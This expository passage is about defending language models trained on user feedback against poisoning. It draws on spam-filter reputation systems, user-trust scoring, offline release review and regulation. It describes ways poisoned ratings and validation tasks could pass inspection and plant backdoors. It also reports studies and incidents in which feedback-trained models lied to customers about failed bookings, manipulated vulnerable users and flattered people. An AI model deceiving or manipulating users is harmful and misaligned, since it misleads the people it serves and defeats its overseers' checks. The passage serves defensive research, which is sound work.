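All of this assumes that a reviewer's judgment is better than what it replaces. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) found that for spam it was often no better. The study used 80,476 company emails from a public collection, which web volunteers had labeled as spam or legitimate. Each message had at least two labels, so one could stand for a user's report and another for an adjudicator's decision. The two labels disagreed on 10% of the messages, from which Cormack and Kołcz estimated a random error rate of 5.2% in each.

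The best filter, trained on these faulty labels, had an estimated error of 0.85%, lower than even that of the labels the collection's organisers had carefully prepared. This is possible because a filter learns from many similar messages, and mistakes in different directions tend to cancel out.

Cormack and Kołcz compared two sets of labels without knowing which labels were correct. They looked only at the messages on which the two sets disagreed and checked which set an independent third labeller agreed with more often. The third labeller only has to be better than chance. They defined the correct label as the one most people in the volunteers' position would give, so when the organisers and volunteers differ on principle, the organisers are counted as wrong. But the volunteers were reading strangers' mail, much as a reviewer of chatbot ratings reads strangers' conversations. A second collection,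 labelled by the people who had received the mail, seemed to have a similar amount of random error.

Reviewing language-model feedback is probably harder. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes preference data as noisy even without an attack, because the comparisons are difficult, experts are scarce and annotators differ systematically. Conversations also rarely repeat, so a model has fewer chances to average out the mistakes.

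Reviewers with an error rate of 5% can still be useful against an attacker, because random mistakes don't push the model in any particular direction and poison does. But a developer can't treat a rejection as a sign of an attack. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of honest examples, a day's sample of 10,000 produces about 500 false rejections and at most a handful of true ones. Cormack and Kołcz's result also came from honest mistakes, and a filter that learns well despite random errors may do badly when the errors all favour one spammer.

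### Poison that passes inspection

A careful reader can catch an example with bad content. In Sanderson and colleagues' first stage, the trigger phrase looks natural but the answer that follows is openly harmful, so any reader would reject it. The gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted is just as easy to spot. Insecure code takes more expertise to spot, because the program works and the fault may be a single setting.

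The SpamBayes attacks are harder to stop this way because the attack messages are spam, and a careful reviewer will confirm that label. Although a message containing a whole dictionary would look odd, one mentioning a few companies and their products would look normal. Nelson and colleagues left out inspecting the training mail for attacks because they expected it to lead to an arms race.

Language models are vulnerable to the same attack. Suppose an attacker wants a model to recommend one accounting program over its rivals. He asks questions for which that program is a reasonable choice and gives a thumbs up whenever the model names it. Each answer is accurate and each rating is defensible. The harm comes from which conversations he chooses to reward, and a reviewer who reads one conversation at a time can't see that pattern. To find it, the developer would have to count how often the program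 appears in the feedback and check who is praising it, which raises the question of whose feedback to accept.

AI graders would make human review much more efficient. If a grader read all million ratings and flagged 90 of the 100 poisoned ones along with 1% of the honest ones, people would need to check about 10,000 flagged ratings. That is the same workload as the random audit, but they would see 90 poisoned ratings instead of one. If the developer dropped everything flagged without checking it, the model would train on about 990,000 honest ratings and ten poisoned ones. Training only on a random 1% of the ratings would keep out more of the poisoned ones but discard nearly all the honest data.

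The 90% is the weak point of this calculation, because an attacker can test examples on a similar grader and submit those that pass. A developer could use several graders, much as Cormack and Kołcz combined the verdicts of many spam filters. The resulting labels had fewer errors than either the volunteers' or the organisers'. They also warned of "group think", since all the filters relied on the text of the message and could make the same mistakes. Language models that grade feedback may well have more in common than those filters did, especially if one developer trained them all.

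Graders are more reliable when a program can check the answer. Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO, a training method often used with rewards that a program calculates, because they judged it robust to poisoned preference data in their setting. But code that skips a security check can pass every test of its output, so someone has to think to test for the missing check.

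## Restricting whose feedback counts

An account's history can expose an attacker even if each of their ratings passes inspection. For example, forty thumbs up from one user for the same accounting program would look odd. Developers can therefore assess users as well as individual ratings, and train only on feedback from trusted users or give it more weight.

### Honest, competent or accountable

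"Trusted" has at least three meanings here. An honest user gives ratings that reflect their real opinion of the answers. A competent user is usually right about which answers are good. The developer can identify an accountable user and penalise them for abuse. A person can have any of these qualities without the others.

A novice programmer might ask for code that downloads a web page, run the code, and give it a thumbs up because it works. The rating is honest but wrong, because the code skips a security check the novice has never heard of. A spammer recognises spam better than almost anyone but lies about it. Accountability doesn't guarantee honesty or competence. For example, a software company might hold a business account under its real name while its employees upvote every answer that recommends its product. The model's developer could cancel the contract, but would first have to show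 that the ratings were insincere. A retired engineer with an anonymous free account may have nothing at stake and still rate carefully and well.

Developers can choose trusted users with a fixed list or by the quality of their past feedback. With a list, developers choose people for who they are, before those people have rated anything. Staff and paid experts are accountable to an employer, and a hiring test can check their competence. Developers can also list verified customers, but verification shows only that somebody paid. Lists are fairly easy to guard, but they yield much less feedback than a popular service collects from all its users.

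A developer can choose whom to trust by track record, accepting feedback only from users whose past feedback turned out to be right. This group can grow with the service, but the developer needs a way to tell which feedback was right, and an attacker can also build a good record.

### Cloudmark's reporters

Cloudmark's spam filter relied on records. When a user reported a message, Cloudmark's software reduced it to a fingerprint, a short number designed to be the same for near-identical messages. According to Prakash and O'Donnell, in *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems*, several trusted members had to corroborate a report before the system acted on it. (Prakash founded the company, and O'Donnell worked there.)

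Cloudmark's white paper *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* gives the fullest account of how members earned that trust. The service filtered mail for some 180 million people at the time. The company began with a few hand-picked reporters, and everyone else started with a trust level of zero. When trusted reporters agreed that a message was spam, one of the first people to report it received a small reward. Members who disagreed with the trusted majority lost trust faster than they could gain it.

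Cloudmark treated some disagreement as legitimate. If trusted reporters were split over a newsletter, the system marked it as contested and applied each recipient's settings.

Cloudmark claims that a spammer would have to behave like a good recipient for a long time to gain one trusted identity, and could then do only negligible damage with it. The company was selling the system and gives no measurements to support this. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, noted how little Cloudmark had published and built a similar system that they could test. Each user has a trust level $t$ between 0 and 1, which changes as follows:

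$$t\leftarrow t+a(1-t)\quad\text{after a reward,}\qquad t\leftarrow(1-b)\,t\quad\text{after a penalty.}$$

A user can earn at most one reward a day but incur any number of penalties. An account that starts at zero and earns a reward every day has a trust level of $1-(1-a)^n$ after $n$ days. If $a=0.1$ and the system trusts users above 0.9, the account becomes trusted after 22 days. With $b=0.9$, one false "not spam" report then cuts its trust to 0.09, and it needs 21 more daily rewards to recover. For their tests on real mail, Zheleva and colleagues used more generous settings, with $a=0.3$ and a threshold of 0.3, so an account could qualify in a day or two.

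A spammer can also easily earn rewards by being the first to report his own spam. Zheleva and colleagues suggested rewarding a random selection of the early reporters instead of the first, though they used the simpler rule in their tests on real mail.

They also simulated 1,000 users, of whom 15% were malicious. With strict settings ($a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$), no malicious users remained in the trusted group, but 22% of the honest users were also left out. With $a=0.5$ and $b=0.1$, every honest user got in and 14% of the group was malicious. The malicious users in these runs were impatient and reported spam correctly only 30% of the time. When they always reported correctly, they got in even under the strict settings and made up somewhat less than 20% of the trusted group, roughly their share of all users.

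The tests on real mail used 30 days of reports from a large provider. A group of 34,803 trusted reporters, under 1% of all accounts, caught 43.8% of the spam campaigns that had got past the provider's existing filter. A campaign counted as caught if a single trusted user reported it. When Zheleva and colleagues required more than one, the share caught fell considerably, because most people rarely report anything.

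If a second trusted opinion was often missing even for spam, it will be rarer still for chatbot conversations. This is a serious obstacle to copying the method for language models, so the developer needs something else to compare a person's rating with.

### Scoring users with a model

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, checked users' labels against a model's own predictions. Their experiments are the most direct early test of applying user-level trust to chatbot feedback. In their benchmark, SafetyMix, users submit messages labelled safe or unsafe, and a small language model with 128 million parameters learns from those labels to classify new messages. The messages came from paid workers, and the researchers added the false labels themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

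To check a label, they trained the model on the rest of the data and asked it to classify the message. Let $y$ be the user's label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and let $p$ be the model's estimate of the probability that the message is unsafe. The trustworthiness of the example is

$$f(x)=yp+(1-y)(1-p),$$

which is the probability that the model gives to the user's label. One of their methods then combines this with the user's record:

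$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g(\text{the user's other examples}).$$

Here $g$ is the average of $f$ over everything else the user submitted, and $\alpha$ sets how much the example itself counts. The method removes examples that score below a threshold.

Say that Anna and Ben both submit the same message and label it safe, while the model thinks there is a 60% chance that it is unsafe. For both of them $f(x)=0.4$. Anna's other examples average 0.9 and Ben's average 0.3. With $\alpha=0.5$, Anna's example scores $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.9=0.65$ and Ben's scores $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.3=0.35$. A threshold of 0.5 keeps her label and drops his. With $\alpha=1$ their records would count for nothing, and the filter would drop both. (Ju and colleagues state that $\alpha=0$ gives the method without user records, but by their printed formula it is $\alpha=1$.)

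They also tried removing every example from users who disagreed with the model too often, and a combined filter that did this and then removed individual doubtful labels from the remaining users. The table gives the final classifier's percentage error rate when half the users are helpful and the other half behave as described. Guessing would give 50%.

| Behaviour of the other half | No filtering | Examples only | Whole users only | Users and examples | Weighted score | Perfect removal |
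|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also helpful | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Flip 80% of their labels | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Mark everything safe | 21 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
| Label carelessly | 16 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Submit only hard unsafe text, marked safe | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 | 30 | 5 |

Against users who flip labels, the combined filter achieves most of the error reduction that perfect removal would. Taking the user into account clearly helps, since filtering by example alone leaves an error of 19%. Banning whole users leaves a higher error still, because even these malicious users label a fifth of their messages correctly and the ban discards those too.

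When every user is helpful, filtering can only do harm, and it raises the error from 4% to as much as 6%. That increase is worth accepting if attacks are common. But half the users in this benchmark are malicious, and a service where one user in a thousand is malicious would see most of the increase in error with much less benefit. The combined filter also removed many good examples. Against the label-flippers, it found 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad.

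The users in the last row of the table are the most worrying for language models. They submit only unsafe text that is hard for a classifier to detect, such as a cruel remark with no rude words in it, and they always mark it safe. Ju and colleagues point out that the training data then contains no correctly labelled examples of this kind. Little in the data contradicts the false labels, so the model may rate the users who supplied them as reliable. The weighted score found only 7% of the bad examples. Poisoned ratings on a subject that nobody else rates would cause a developer the same problem.

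In that row, removing whole users took out 63% of the bad examples and, on the reported figures, nothing else, yet the error rose from 21% to 38%. This is odd because removing only bad data should help, and Ju and colleagues don't explain why it didn't. Each run used only 200 training messages, from roughly 20 users, so the individual percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

The method also depends on most labels being right. If half the users flip 80% of their labels, 40% of all labels are wrong, and the model can still learn the correct labels from the other 60%. If more than half of all labels were wrong, the model would learn the attackers' labels instead, and the method would start removing honest users.

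### BlenderBot 3 and its users

Meta could try this on a real chatbot. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters that any adult in the United States could talk to on a public website. The researchers wanted to learn from ordinary users because paid workers are expensive and talk about whatever they are instructed to. They planned to retrain the model in large successive batches, and expected some users to try to corrupt it.

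Ju and colleagues took 527 messages from 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3 and had three paid workers judge each one. An existing safety classifier scored the messages, either singly or together with the same person's other messages. Adding the other messages made it easier to pick out the bad ones, which supports the idea that people who misbehave tend to do so repeatedly. The result is weaker evidence about feedback, because the workers judged users' messages, not their ratings of the chatbot, and the researchers didn't retrain BlenderBot 3 on the filtered data for this test.

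The same group then studied the ratings themselves. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations and classed about a quarter as adversarial, meaning that a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of their messages. They then paid workers to judge samples of the chatbot's replies.

The workers rated 82.5% of the replies with no user feedback as good, compared with 89.7% of the replies users had liked, so a thumbs up gave fairly little information. A thumbs down gave more, since the workers rated only 38.4% of the replies flagged as off topic as good. But they also rated 53.2% of the replies that users had called nonsensical as good. It isn't clear who was right in those cases, since the user knew what the question meant.

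In adversarial conversations, 80.9% of the liked replies were good, against 76.6% of those without feedback. Users who send offensive messages apparently still tend to like the better replies, so ignoring them altogether would waste some information. (The classifier looked for offensive messages, so a polite poisoner would count as a standard user.)

Xu and colleagues then trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, and the share of replies judged good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%. They used the workers' judgments as well as the users' feedback and changed the training method, so the gain can't be credited to choosing the right users. But it shows that a developer can get useful training data from a public that includes many hostile people, at least with paid workers to help interpret it.

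### How trusted accounts go bad

Ju and colleagues assume that malicious users misbehave at a constant rate from the start. A more careful attacker would build up a good record first, and the weighted score would then work in the attacker's favour.

Suppose he submits 90 honest ratings with $f=0.9$ and then ten poisoned ones with $f=0.4$. For each poisoned rating, his other 99 ratings average about 0.85, so with $\alpha=0.5$ the rating scores 0.63 and passes the threshold of 0.5. A filter that used the same threshold but ignored his record would drop it. Ten such accounts could supply the hundred poisoned examples that were enough in Hillel and colleagues' dilution test, but they would first have to submit 900 honest ratings about recipes and cover letters.

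Cloudmark relied on a penalty to deter spammers who patiently built up trusted accounts. If a spammer used such an account to vouch for his own mail, other recipients would contradict him and he would lose that trust. This works if others see the same message and quickly expose the false report. With a chatbot, other users may never contradict the poisoned ratings, so the attacker could keep his good standing and use it again.

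Keeping a separate trust score for each subject would help, because a good record on recipes would not make a user more trusted on accounting software. But each score would be based on much less feedback, and on rare subjects almost nobody would have a record.

An attacker can also skip the wait by hijacking accounts that already have good records. The penalty then falls on the real owner, so it doesn't deter the attacker either. The spammers who voted from compromised webmail accounts could have hijacked accounts like these. With the settings Zheleva and colleagues used for real mail, and 34,803 trusted reporters, about 230 accounts that had only just qualified could together have got a rival's newsletter blocked. That is far fewer than the webmail study flagged. If trust faded without recent activity, there would be fewer good accounts to steal, and a cap like Hotmail's would limit the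 influence of each one.

The more ordinary risk with paid raters is carelessness, since raters who earn the same for a careless judgment as for a careful one have a reason to hurry. The closest evidence comes from the careless users in SafetyMix, who replaced most of their labels with random ones. They did about half as much damage as users who flipped labels, and removing doubtful examples reduced the error to 8%, close to the 6% that perfect removal achieved.

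Employers can also catch careless raters by testing them. When Ju and colleagues hired workers to judge the BlenderBot 3 messages, they included a conversation for which they knew the correct judgment and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong. Shortcuts that many raters share are harder to catch. If most raters prefer longer or more confident-sounding answers, they will agree with one another, so their records will look excellent.

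### When honest feedback misleads

Even honest, careful users can reward answers that are bad for them, and a model trained on their ratings can learn to produce more of those answers. In 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter its users, with no attacker involved.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how far this can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model already trained to be safe, and had it talk to users simulated by another language model, which rated each response from 1 to 10. They labeled the highest-rated 1/16 of conversations thumbs up and the lowest-rated 1/16 thumbs down, trained the model on them with KTO (the method Hillel and colleagues also used), and repeated the process with the new model.

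The conversations covered four situations:

- People with a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking, sought support from a chatbot therapist.
- Customers asked the model to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool always failed without their seeing it.
- People wondered whether to try something risky for the first time.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

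Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model told customers that failed bookings had gone through. It endorsed extreme political opinions and played down the risks of things people were unsure about trying. In one conversation it encouraged a pharmacist with a lottery addiction to take medication from her pharmacy and sell it.

The customers with failed bookings couldn't see the error message, so a confirmation looked like good service. They weren't lying or gullible. Experts in their place would have made the same mistake, and so would people with an excellent record of past ratings.

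In those runs, the model could win over every simulated user this way. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for the therapy conversations, since many people value hearing a hard truth. So they made most users rate sensibly and had a minority reward the therapist for endorsing their habit. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from their profiles and encourage their habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The profiles described these people as easily led, but removing that cue did not change the result.

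The 2% figure probably understates how much these users influenced the training. Only the top sixteenth of conversations, about 6%, counted as thumbs up, so if these users gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied nearly a third of the positive examples. Real services may have a similar imbalance, because most people never rate anything and those who do may feel most strongly.

The result resembles an unintended backdoor triggered by a user's profile. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect it. With 2% of users open to manipulation, the trained model scored no differently on those tests than the original model.

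Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety training data into every round, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on the safety tests, so a developer relying on those scores might have thought the problem was solved.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini vet the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The vetoes often helped, though no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, they stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it learned instead to talk customers out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the therapy and political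 conversations, the vetoes removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

These simulations are artificial in some details. The booking tool fails every time, unlike any real one, and the ratings came from a language model simulating what a vulnerable person would reward. Llama-3-8B is also small by current standards, though the harmful behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters too. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they provide little evidence about how often it happens in commercial products.

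It isn't clear that restricting feedback based on users' track records would have prevented the manipulation. The minority in the therapy conversations rated consistently and meant what they said, so a check for dishonesty would not flag them. A filter that compared users with the majority might exclude them for rewarding answers that others would reject. That would remove the incentive to manipulate them, but it would also discard their complaints when the model treated them badly.

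Paid raters offer a better defence here because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can't learn to treat one rater differently from another. Williams and colleagues note that this protection weakens when raters hold the conversations themselves, because their messages reveal something about them. A model can also still exploit weaknesses that most raters share. Williams and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and others in which training on human ratings made models better at persuading people that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right.

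## Restricting when an update reaches users

Training on ratings from honest people can produce a model that its developer doesn't want, even when every example and account passes the developer's checks. The developer can look for this by training in offline-reviewed batches. It collects a set of data and trains a separate copy of the model on it. Users keep talking to the old version until the developer has tested and approved the copy. This restriction alone doesn't limit what the model learns or from whom.

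### From frozen data to full release

A full review has six steps:

1. Freeze the data. Nothing more can enter the batch, so the developer can search all of it for patterns, such as a hundred accounts praising the same accounting program. If the new model misbehaves, the developer also knows exactly which examples went into it.
2. Train a copy. The live model stays as it was, and the developer can check whether the copy's weights moved in an unusual way, as Hu and Duan did to find poisoned batches.
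3. Compare the copy with the live model on the same tests. This catches lost abilities and any bad habit for which somebody has written a test.
4. Have people use the copy. They may notice a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as an odd tone.
5. Release it to a few users. Their requests are more varied than any set of test questions and can expose faults that staff would never run into.
6. Widen the release or withdraw it. Withdrawal limits how long a fault lasts, provided that the developer kept the old version.

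A small trial release is best at catching common faults. If a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of conversations, a trial of $n$ conversations includes it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 30,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including it. But the fault would appear in only about three of those conversations, and someone would have to notice it. If the fault is a backdoor whose trigger phrase only the attacker knows, $p$ is practically zero until the attacker uses the phrase.

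A trial can even make a harmful model look better. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to manipulate the users who rated its harmful answers highly, so a trial that measured approval would have recorded an improvement. A trial on a small share of a large service's users can also affect many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a release to 1% of them would have reached five million people.

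Inspecting the data and testing the resulting model each catch problems that the other misses. Someone reading the data would spot the openly harmful answers that Sanderson and colleagues planted, but tests of the trained model would probably miss the backdoor. For the accounting program, a reader would probably miss the data's effect on recommendations, but a test could reveal it. If the live model recommends the program in 20% of relevant answers and the new one in 60%, a simple count exposes the change, provided that someone thinks to make it.

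Testing the model is also easier to scale than reading the ratings. A developer needs more readers as the number of ratings grows, but can run the same tests on an update built from ten thousand ratings or ten million.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a review of this kind in place when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them in one model and evaluated that model before launch. The evaluation had four parts:

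- Offline tests measured ability in mathematics, coding and conversation, as well as personality and general usefulness.
- Experts on the staff spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called a "vibe check".
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered the direct harm that a malicious user could do.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model. OpenAI looked at their thumbs up and thumbs down, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product.

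The update included fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, which scores each response and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, so adding one reduces the relative influence of the others.

A simplified example shows how that can tip a model into flattery. Suppose the score is

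$$R=r_{\text{main}}+w\,r_{\text{thumbs}},$$

where $r_{\text{main}}$ is the score from the existing signals, $r_{\text{thumbs}}$ is the score from user feedback, and $w$ is the weight of the new signal. A candid answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer wins as long as $w$ is below 0.4, and above that the flattering one does. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI's diagnosis has the same form. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

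The offline tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to a handful. Of these, users preferred the answers from the one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

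The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off, but the two accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, and they seem to place this before the launch. If they are right, staff had already identified the problem as sycophancy when OpenAI decided to launch HH.

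OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had liked it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the written instructions that precede every conversation, which reduced the flattery without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

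Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates made the model too sycophantic, and the previous version, GG, was one of them. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that GG was better than its predecessor at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. A rollback restores a whole version, so a developer who wants to undo one bad behavior may have to give up unrelated improvements. Because GG was already too sycophantic, a test that checked only whether HH flattered people more than GG did would have understated the problem.

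OpenAI promised that behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the experts' hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In its first statement, it had said it would change how it used feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

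Two things went wrong here, and they need different remedies. First, OpenAI's pre-launch review had no test for sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Better tests would help with this, since a review of a finished model finds only what its tests measure and what its human testers happen to notice. Second, the testers did notice something, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval. That was a decision about whom to believe, and OpenAI has since called it wrong.

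That is easier to see in hindsight. A vague feeling that a model is slightly off is weak evidence, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had such doubts about updates that turned out fine. A company that held back every release over one tester's unease might release very little. But these testers had an advantage over the trial users because they judged the model against the company's intentions rather than by how much they enjoyed its answers.

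### Keeping the tests out of contributors' reach

The A/B test also shared a weakness with the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs up and then counted thumbs up among the signs that training had succeeded. An answer that wins approval for the wrong reason does well in both, so doing well in both is weak evidence that the model is good. An attacker who can influence both the training data and the tests could exploit this deliberately, though nobody set out to deceive OpenAI in this case.

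Koh, Lee and colleagues (*When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, 2026) tested this on a system that learns by rewriting its own instructions, while the model's weights stay fixed. An optimizer runs the model on training tasks, compares its answers with reference answers, and proposes edits to a text file of advice that the model reads before each task. In a small, automatic version of offline review, the optimizer then tests the edited file on separate validation tasks and keeps it only if it scores higher than the current one.

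The attacker in the study could contribute tasks and reference answers but could not directly change the model, the optimizer or the file. He wanted to get a rule into the file that would make the model give a fixed wrong answer whenever a certain marker appeared in the question.

The optimizer repeatedly wrote the bad rule into candidate files when ten of the 100 training tasks were poisoned. When the validation set was clean, none of those candidates beat the current file, so the rule never took effect. The researchers also poisoned 5, 10 or 20 of the 100 validation tasks, and in each of those runs the optimizer adopted the rule and kept it.

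In the run with ten poisoned validation tasks, the winning candidate was scored correct on 77 of the 100 tasks, against 70 for the file it replaced. The candidate's 77 were all ten poisoned tasks and 67 of the 90 clean ones. If the old file's 70 were all clean tasks, as seems likely, the new file was slightly worse on the clean tasks and won only because of the poisoned ones.

Koh and colleagues ran each of these conditions only once, and chance clearly played a part. When they varied the amount of training data and poison, five poisoned examples among 50 got a rule accepted, but 20 among 200 did not. So the runs show that poisoned tests can help a bad rule get accepted, but not how often this happens.

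Clean tests weren't enough either. When the researchers raised the training set to 400 tasks and poisoned 30% of them, the bad rule passed a clean validation check in all three runs. The final files produced the attacker's answer on all 200 test questions that contained the marker and on none of the 200 that didn't. In the one run with a matching unpoisoned version, ordinary accuracy was almost the same, at 169 correct answers out of 200 against 171. (Poisoning 30% of the data is far beyond what an attacker could manage on a large service.)

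This is partly because the optimizer accepts or rejects a file as a whole. In a follow-up test, adding the bad rule alone left the validation score at 0.17. A useful, unrelated edit raised it to about 0.37, and adding both gave 0.38. The bad rule, which looked harmless, therefore passed the check because it was in the same file as the useful edit. Updates to a model's weights have the same weakness, because the developer releases all of a batch's effects together. Koh and colleagues suggest scoring a candidate again with each edit left out in turn, though they haven't tested this as a defence. It would be expensive for a language model, since a batch with 20 sources of data would need 20 extra training runs. It also wouldn't expose a rule that has no effect on the validation score.

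In a second setting, where the model edited spreadsheets, the attack's exact rule never survived to the final file, even when some validation tasks were poisoned. The optimizer tended to rewrite specific instructions as general advice, which removed the details the attack needed. The study tested only one optimizer and one model. Text is also much easier to repair than weights. Deleting the bad rule from the file eliminated the behaviour at once, which isn't possible when training has spread a habit over billions of weights.

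The point about validation should still apply, because it doesn't depend on what the system edits. If contributors supply the answers used to decide whether an update passes, they can influence its approval. A developer therefore needs tests that contributors can't write or change, and preferably can't see.

Keeping attackers from influencing the tests is hard because a developer also wants the tests to resemble real use, which means drawing on user traffic. One compromise is to take the questions from ordinary traffic but have staff decide what counts as a good answer. An attacker could then get a few odd questions into the test set but couldn't control how answers are judged.

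### Why each update needs its own tests

A model's test results may no longer hold if its weights change after testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues on this basis against letting models learn continuously while they serve users. Developers now usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, so users get the model that evaluators examined. A model that learned from every conversation would start to differ from the tested version on its first day in use.

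The post describes a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps learning after it passes its safety tests. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason for asking, such as being paid to look for weaknesses in a client's systems. The assistant learns that people who object are usually honest, and it gradually refuses less. The original finding about its refusals is then out of date, even though nobody has attacked the assistant. It might also learn about security flaws from experts who discuss them for good reasons.

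These are thought experiments, and the post acknowledges that continual learning at scale hasn't reached the leading models. The logic is sound, but it doesn't make every old result worthless. A model trained on a thousand more recipe ratings probably still does mathematics as well as it did last week. It is hard, though, to know which results still hold. A stable score on a general test doesn't guarantee that a particular safeguard has survived, since the poisoned ratings of Hillel and colleagues left such a score almost unchanged.

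Offline batches solve the problem in principle, because each release is a fixed model that the developer can test before anyone uses it. The amount of testing depends on how often the developer releases, so monthly updates need 12 rounds a year and hourly ones need 8,760. Frequent releases leave no time for expert examination that takes weeks, but developers can still run automated tests, as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does before each release.

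Testing each update only against the one before it can miss slow drift. If a developer accepts any update that lowers the rate of correct refusals by no more than one percentage point, a year of monthly updates could lower the rate by 12 points without any update failing. The developer can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly proposes limiting how far a model may move from its evaluated state before it needs a new evaluation. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learned in use, and separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that keep learning. It says none of these ideas is fully developed.

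### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical software have dealt with this for longer. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Software that improves with new data would need repeated applications. A December 2022 law therefore lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

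The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says that a plan for software that uses AI should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol has to state in advance what results a modified version must achieve. A plan can cover changes people make by hand and changes the software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning.

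For example, a manufacturer of software that flags suspicious skin lesions could commit to retraining it on new images every quarter and releasing each new version only if it still detects a stated share of cancers. The FDA would approve this procedure once, but the manufacturer would have to test every version.

Some of the details address the problems described above. Test data should be independent of training data, never reach the algorithm during training, and generally come from different sites. Many devices reach the market by being shown to be equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the new one must be compared with the version that the FDA originally cleared, which guards against drift from one product to the next.

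The FDA's guidance isn't binding. The current edition was issued in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission.

The European Union has taken a similar approach in its AI Act, whose strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment included them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include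 Microsoft and Apple, adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

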